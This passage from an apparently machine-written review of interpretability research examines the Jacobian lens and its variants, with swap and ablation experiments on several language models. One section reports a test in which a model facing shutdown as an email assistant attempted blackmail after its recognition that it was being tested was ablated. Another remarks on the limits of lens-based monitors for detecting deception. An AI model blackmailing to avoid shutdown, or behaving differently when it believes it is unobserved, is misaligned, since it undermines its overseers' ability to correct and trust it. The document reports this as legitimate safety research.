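and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total, especially in later layers. The large values formed two patterns. Some connected a position to itself or its neighbours, so they mainly concern the next token. Others belonged to a few positions that influenced many later ones or received influence from many earlier ones.

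They then rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen3-8B from selected pairs, using 200 texts, and tested it on six kinds of prompt. The table shows the average number of final layers, counted back from the last, at which the lens's top token is the actual next token. It also shows the average number of combinations of layer and position at which an unstated intermediate concept appears among the top ten tokens.

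| Pairs of positions included | Layers showing the next token | Places showing the concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Largest 50% | 0.98 | 18.6 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Keeping only the largest 10–20% of pairs improved the readout of concepts by almost a fifth, so most of the others seem to add noise. The readout improved a lot for prompts in other languages but got slightly worse for prompts that require two steps of factual recall.

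The table also raises a question about Nanda's explanation of why the J-lens works, which emphasises later positions. After the name "Michael Jordan", "basketball" is an unlikely next word but a likely later one, so derivatives of later outputs should reveal it better. Nanda cites tests by Gurnee and colleagues in which versions restricted to a single position only slightly outperformed the logit lens. In Yan and colleagues' test, however, the lens kept about nine tenths of its performance on concepts when all later positions were excluded. The two groups used different models and measures, so it is still unclear how much later positions contribute.

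### How good the readouts are

Most tests of a lens use prompts with a known intermediate step. For the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a lens succeeds if "Mars" appears among its top ten tokens. This measures whether the concept is decodable, while swaps and ablations provide separate evidence about whether the model uses it.

The J-lens performed badly in a replication on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. In the small model's early layers, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it 43rd or better. The J-lens was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, where it should have had an advantage.

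The replication estimated the matrices from 30 texts instead of about a thousand, but this is probably not the main reason it failed, since using 150 texts hardly changed the results and Nanda needed only ten prompts. The models were tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The test also scored the tokens the model would output, not unstated intermediate concepts. The replication is good evidence that the J-lens doesn't improve on the logit lens in every model, but weak evidence about large models.

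Common words can distort such comparisons. In GPT-2, the last step adds a fixed number to each token's score, and these numbers correlate at 0.66 with the log of the token's frequency. Removing them made both lenses much worse but didn't change which was better. A lens can also score well by returning punctuation. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each J-lens matrix, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices across all 60 prompts came from a set of nine filler tokens.

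*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) controls for this bias in a language model that receives images through an added component. The test measures how often "dog" outranks "cat" on the parts of a photograph that show a dog, then subtracts how often "dog" outranks "cat" on parts that show a cat. The J-lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it ranked "dog" above "cat" even on cats. On three smaller Qwen models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the J-lens was weak and the logit lens did better in late layers.

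The R-lens improves the readouts by changing the backward pass. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* holds normalisation denominators and one factor of each activation function constant, as Golden does, but does not change the gradient through attention. It also halves the gradient through each branch of a product. For $y = ab$ with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12 although the output is 6. Halving the gradients reduces each score to 3, so they add up to the output.

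With these changes, "basketball" first appeared on the name "Jordan" at layer 4 instead of layer 20, and "Japan" first appeared on "sushi" at layer 2 instead of layer 14. The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses fitted on 25 prompts, confirms that the model's forward computation is identical for both methods, so only the gradients differ.

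The R-lens post attributes the improvement to smaller errors accumulating over the layers. The Swish example suggests that frozen slopes also help because they are better suited to dividing up a whole output, and a lens multiplies its matrix by a whole activation, not by a small change. If so, the R-lens gives better readouts partly because its matrix is no longer an average of true derivatives.

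Many concepts take more than one token, and both lenses return only fragments of them. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, a Llama model has to infer "black hole" from a description, and the J-lens returns "black". Their extension, Concept Lens, uses these fragments and the prompt to generate candidate phrases, then scores each phrase against the activation. In five models, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. A phrase's rank is stronger evidence about the activation than its presence on the list, because the prompt helps generate the candidates.

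Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. They observed that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so the lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the averages using learned weights. It also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

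The learned weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a construction with eight clusters per layer. Its weights can be negative, so the final matrix can subtract the average effect measured in some contexts. Such a matrix may be a better decoder, but its entries no longer estimate the average effect of a small intervention. Showing that one of its word directions influences the output requires an experiment on the model itself.

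## Whether the concepts read by the Jacobian lens are used

When the Jacobian lens returns "spider" for an activation, the concept can be decoded from it, but the model might still answer the question without using that concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues altered the concepts the lens returned and recorded how the answers changed. They worked with three Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Other groups have since tried similar experiments on open models.

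### Swapping spider for ant

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never names the animal, and neither does the answer, "8". Yet in the middle layers the lens returns "spider". A lens-coordinate swap replaces that concept with "ant" in four steps:

1. Take the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" at one layer, $v_s$ and $v_t$, and make them the two columns of a matrix $V$.
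2. Compute $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two numbers in $c$ are the amounts of each direction that best fit the activation $h$.
3. Exchange the two amounts, which gives $h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$, where $\sigma$ swaps the entries of $c$. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same.
4. Do this at every token position over a band of layers, and let the model finish.

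Suppose $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (4.6, 0.8, 2)$. Then $h = 4v_s + v_t + (0, 0, 2)$, where the last term is orthogonal to both directions. Swapping the coefficients 4 and 1 gives $h' = v_s + 4v_t + (0, 0, 2) = (3.4, 3.2, 2)$. Taking the dot products of $h$ with $v_s$ and $v_t$ would have given 4.6 and 3.4 instead of 4 and 1, because the two directions aren't orthogonal.

After the swap, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". The direction for "ant" comes from derivatives that measure what promotes the word "ant", so if the swap had only pushed that word towards the output, the model would have answered "ant". For the model to answer "6", later layers had to use the new concept to compute the number of legs. This is better evidence of use than the earlier experiment with the opening brace, where the direction promoted the same token that the researchers counted.

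A planned rhyme gave a similar result. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens returned "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned ending to choose the words that led up to it.

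Unlike the interchange interventions described earlier, which copy a value from a run on another input, a coordinate swap exchanges two amounts within the same activation. The altered state may therefore not resemble any state that a question about ants would produce.

### Could the swap insert the answer itself?

Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 questions that require two steps of factual recall, like the one about the spider. In each, they swapped the true concept for one chosen at random from the same category. They counted a swap as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top answer. The success rate was 54% for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded less often in all three models, so the averaged derivatives helped find directions that affect the models' answers.

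These successes would be little evidence that the model uses the concepts if the concept directions partly encoded the answers. If the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", swapping the animals also swaps some of the answer. To check, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap worked. If the concept swap worked only because of this overlap, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

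In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers a related explanation. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might get Paris by adding a "capital city" direction to a representation of general "Frenchness", without first working out that the country is France. Swapping France should then work about as well as swapping Paris. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude because the concept swap was more effective in the layers between the two steps.

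An arithmetic experiment tests this more directly. To evaluate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model can compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing the direction for 42 with the one for 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely as the answer. Replacing the direction for 21 with the one for 63 instead made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. The direction for 63 therefore can't just encode one fixed answer, since its effect depends on which number it replaces. This is what we would expect if later layers carry out the remaining steps on that number.

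In the same experiment, swapping the lens direction of the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the model apparently does the first addition with other representations.

The researchers also changed the intermediate values in Opus 4.5 without using the lens, by adding differences between average activations. Changing the 21 altered the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth, and changing the 42 only at around 79%. Each number first topped the lens's list at about the same depth, so the finding that 21 comes before 42 doesn't depend on the lens.

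*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the approach to models that take images as input. In 40 questions that started from a picture of a national flag, altering components related to the first concept in the chain could redirect the final answer, and altering the second concept as well gave better control. The experimenters excluded tokens for the final answer when selecting what to alter, which removes the most obvious way of inserting the answer.

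### One swap and many questions

If "France" in the lens is a general representation of the country, different parts of the model should be able to use it for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "France" representation with "China" in prompts that asked about France's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to those for China. The swap was identical each time, so the differences between the answers must have come from what later layers did with it.

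A further test swapped one concept for another within each of four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), using four questions per category. The answer for the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept.

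Swaps succeeded more often when the original concept's direction had a higher cosine similarity with the activation before the intervention. This would be expected if the model uses the direction only in some cases. If swaps worked only by forcing in a new concept, the strength of the original one should matter less.

Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number of successes to 101, but this result is weaker evidence that the model uses these concepts. In the earlier numerical example, a double-strength swap would change the amounts from 4 and 1 to −2 and 7, which may be far outside the normal range. Like strong steering, a double-strength swap shows what later layers can respond to, which may differ from what they respond to in an ordinary run.

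### Splitting a concept in two and clamping one part

The J-space, the part of an activation that can be reconstructed from a few lens directions, accounts for less than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. Most of a concept's representation could therefore lie outside the J-space, and the model might use that part just as much.

To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unstated concept in each of 90 two-hop prompts without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each probe into a combination of 25 lens directions, which held about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swaps along the two parts gave very different results:

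| What was swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| Plain lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The 28% for the remainder could arise because later layers read the remainder directly, or because they use it to recompute the concept and write it into the J-space, which then affects the answer. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers recorded the concept's J-space coordinates in an ordinary run and clamped them at those values while swapping the remainder. Any change in the answer then had to come by another route. In mediation analysis terms, the J-space is the mediator and clamping measures the remainder's direct effect.

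For example, let $r$ be the remainder and $j$ the J-space coordinate at one layer. Suppose the coordinate at a later layer is $j' = j + 0.5r$ and the output is $y = j' + 0.1r$. Raising $r$ by 1 raises $y$ by 0.6, but by only 0.1 if $j'$ is clamped, so most of the effect of $r$ passes through the J-space.

The fall from 28% to 6% is good evidence that the remainder works largely through the J-space, but it may understate the remainder's direct effect. Clamping holds the J-space coordinates at their values for the original concept, so they still support the original answer. A swap counts as a success only if the new answer ranks first, so the remainder could have a direct effect too small to overcome this support.

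The probes also reduce the worry about dormant pathways, because the difference between the average activations for two countries arises in ordinary runs. Some worry remains because the researchers still selected the J-space part using directions known to affect the output.

A second experiment tested what the model reports. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer", and after a swap it said "Rugby". The researchers repeated this with concept vectors split into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the plain lens directions. Clamping reduced the remainder's effect to zero.

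The researchers rescaled the two parts to the same magnitude, so these percentages describe changes of equal size. The J-space part holds only 6–7% of the variance, so rescaling increases its size relative to the remainder nearly fourfold. The experiment shows that the J-space part affects reports much more per unit of change than the remainder does, but it gives less information about how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

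### Readable in four tasks but used in two

All these experiments used tasks in which the concept should matter. Gurnee and colleagues also compared tasks in which the lens returned the same concept but the model might not need it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a short passage in Spanish that did not mention its language, followed by one of four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on the language, continuing the passage, or saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. For the last task, they inserted a sentence in French.

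The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at every token of the question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
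| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language switches | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that named the language or depended on inferring something from it. It had little effect on the continuations or on the model's detection of the French sentence. If the model had detected that sentence by comparing it with the "language" coordinate, the swap should have prevented detection, because the coordinate then also represented French.

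The lens read "Spanish" correctly and equally well in all four tasks, and only the intervention showed that the tasks differed in whether the model used the concept. A lens reading therefore cannot show by itself whether the model is using a concept for a task.

The negative results are narrower than the positive ones. The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still get the language from the Spanish words in the passage. When continuing a Spanish text, the model also has many redundant cues to draw on. The experiment shows that these two tasks don't depend on the language coordinate in the question. Establishing whether they depend on similar coordinates within the passage would require a swap there.

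Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this pattern to a theory of the human brain that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. In that theory, a "global workspace" makes a small amount of information widely available for report and reasoning, while routine processing continues without it. In the same collection, researchers at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, say they are uncertain about parts of the case for such a workspace in language models. The claim of causal use requires only that the answers to certain questions depend on the language coordinate. The swaps show this directly, whether or not the analogy holds.

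### Counting characters without showing the count

The model can also use information that the lens does not show. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text whose lines all break at about the same width, and it puts the breaks in the right places. To do this, it has to keep track of line length. Yet when Gurnee and colleagues asked it to continue such texts, almost no numbers appeared in the lens.

In one example, the model was asked how many characters a line had. It answered "46", and the lens showed numbers at 20 token positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, the model answered "F", and the lens showed numbers at even more positions. Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties changed the count to "65", one less than an exact swap would give, and the letter to "S". The line breaks did not move. Eleven passages gave the same pattern.

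The unchanged line breaks are less informative than the unchanged Spanish text. If the coordinates for the numbers are close to zero, exchanging them hardly changes the activation, so the swap could not have had much effect. The experiment does show that the lens can miss information that the model's behaviour depends on, so a concept's absence from the lens is not evidence that the model isn't using it.

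A concept's role can differ between layers. In another experiment, a sentence implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers had little effect when the model was supposed to name the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. The model evidently needs the direction in those earlier layers to avoid saying "France".

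### Removing the most active directions

The swaps test one concept at a time. To measure how much the model relies on the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token position, over a band of layers. They did not remove directions for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply delete the model's answer.

The widest ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from almost perfect to near zero. It hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, or extracting an answer from a passage. Scores for translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on grade-school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written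 steps replace intermediate results it would otherwise have to hold internally.

A preliminary experiment described by Dehaene and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The model received sequences in which the first word determined the last, as with "violin" and "river", and the number of words between them varied. Ablating the J-space impaired the model's predictions of the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

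Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive the ablation "automatic" and those that fail "flexible", but these labels explain less than they seem to. They suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't use it. They also say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. Among tests of factual knowledge, the ablation spared performance on a multiple-choice test but damaged it on a quiz with free answers. This may simply be because choosing among a few letters takes more damage to disrupt.

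Ablations are harder to interpret when the model writes a long text. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered an executive's affair and learned that the executive planned to shut the assistant down. The model called the situation a test in 71% of 180 runs and never attempted blackmail. The lens returned words such as "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers ablated the directions for such words, the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

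This could mean that the model had been using its internal recognition of the test to decide how to act. Nanda suggests a simpler explanation in the review. The ablation makes the model less likely to write that it is being tested, and what a model has written affects what it does next, so the concept might matter only through the written words. The two-hop experiments don't have this problem because the researchers measured the very next token.

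### Replication on Qwen

Nanda's review includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens computed from 25 prompts. The results were mixed:

- Swaps between languages worked, as did the tests of the lens on misspelled words.
- Swapping the item that the model was thinking of changed its report in the expected direction, but only weakly.
- On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.
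- The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed.

The two-hop result matters most for causal use because it removes the main answer to the objection that the swap inserts the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related. A harder set of questions would test this. Replication errors or a less capable model could explain the other failures. So far, the evidence that multi-step reasoning uses the intermediate concepts the lens reads is much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

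Nanda also expects the lens to produce many false positives, either because the method makes errors or because people misinterpret the words it returns. The method's errors should matter more for interventions than for reading. A noisy direction can still rank the right word highly, but removing that direction removes only part of the concept. Subtracting more of the direction compensates, but also adds more of the error to the activation.

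Some of Qwen's tokens are whole Chinese phrases, and in experiments on the model the lens returned phrases such as "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. Removing the directions for these phrases had little effect. Subtracting a larger multiple of them made the model miss the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praise eggs as a healthy breakfast instead. The researchers had selected this example to illustrate the effect, but over repeated runs on several prompts the model also recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay less often. They subtracted as much as they could while keeping the text coherent, so Nanda does not rule out that this damaged the model more generally.

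### When a swap fails

A successful swap shows that later layers respond to the new concept in a way that fits the task. A swap can fail for at least three reasons: the model may not use the concept, it may represent the concept along a different direction, or it may have already used the concept before the layer where the researcher intervened.

*MicroLens* (2026) shows that a swap may work at only a few layers. The prompt asked for the opposite of "undue", and the model answered "due". Swapping the lens direction for "undue" with the one for "rural" changed the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens returned formatting tokens for both words, so the swap exchanged directions that had little to do with either meaning. From layer 21, later token positions already held information about the word, and changing it at its original position made no difference.

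Swapping another pair of words, "comfortable" and "unfold", did not work at any layer. The lens did not rank "comfortable" among its top five tokens until layer 23, after later positions had already read the word. A researcher who relied on swaps alone might have concluded that the model wasn't using the word it had been asked about.

Copying a whole activation avoids having to choose a direction. In the same work, the researchers replaced the activation at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan. Doing this at any layer up to 21 changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo", but at later layers the answer stayed "Moscow". The model therefore depended on the activation at that position even in early layers, where the lens is least reliable. This test is less precise, however, because the copy transfers everything that differs between Russia and Japan.

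The failure with number words is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representations of them may not align with the lens directions for those words. Their arithmetic experiment shows that swapping numbers can work, so the failure doesn't extend to all uses of numbers.

Concepts that take several tokens provide a clearer case of a poorly aligned direction. A Claude model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. The lens has no direction for "Tchaikovsky", only for fragments such as "tch", and swapping fragments did not change the answer. The researchers then built a direction for the whole name from the average activation just before the model would say it. Swapping this for a direction built the same way for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German". The model had been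 using the composer's identity, and the first swap failed because the fragment directions were poorly aligned with it.

Gong and colleagues made similar swaps on five open models, using directions for whole phrases derived from the J-lens. The new answer cleanly replaced the old one in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model. Adding the new concept without removing the old one had the same effect in 7% to 55% of trials, while only removing the old concept did so in less than 2%. The last result is expected, because removing a concept doesn't favor any particular replacement. Much of a swap's success can therefore come from the added concept. Showing that the model used the original concept also requires measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes when that concept is removed.

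### Who did what to whom

Even when a model uses the concepts that the lens returns, it may represent the relations between them elsewhere. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, so a list of them does not show who treated whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the J-space contains this information in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma models. It uses sets of four sentences that vary each person's role and position separately, so that word order alone cannot reveal the role.

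A linear probe tried to recover a person's role from the activation at the end of the sentence. Guessing would be right half of the time:

| Probe reads from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size as the J-space | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
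| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models clearly represent the roles, but the J-space carries less of this information than a random subspace. Nonlinear probes did no better. This result concerns decodability and requires no intervention, so the faults of swaps don't affect it.

The researchers then pushed activations along a gradient-derived direction meant to make the doctor the one who acts. On the Gemma models, the push made the answer "doctor" more or less likely, depending on its sign. But a change in role should have different effects on sentences where the doctor acts and sentences where the doctor is acted on. By that measure, the push had no more effect than an equal push along a direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. The push evidently changed which word the model tended to output without changing how the model represented who did what.

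This negative result is weak because a basic check of the interventions failed. Swapping "doctor" for "nurse" should have made "nurse" a more likely answer, but it raised the probability of "nurse" by less than half a percentage point in all three models. Dawlah and colleagues intervened at only one layer, whereas the successful swaps in Claude covered a band of layers, which may explain the difference. They acknowledge that their edits may have been too weak to change the roles.

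Ablation gave evidence of use in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Removing the ten most active lens directions at the person's name reduced the model's accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%, while its accuracy on which person matched a professional description stayed at 92%. Removing random directions caused almost no drop in accuracy. Two other versions of the lens gave the same result. The ablation did not cause this drop in Qwen. In the smaller Gemma model, it reduced accuracy on both questions, so its effect there was not specific to roles.

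It is unclear what the ablation removed from Gemma-3-27B-IT, since a probe finds hardly any information about roles in that model's J-space. The model may need something in the J-space to compute the roles, even though it stores the result elsewhere. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor based on the lens could miss an important difference, because it might return the same words for "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model".
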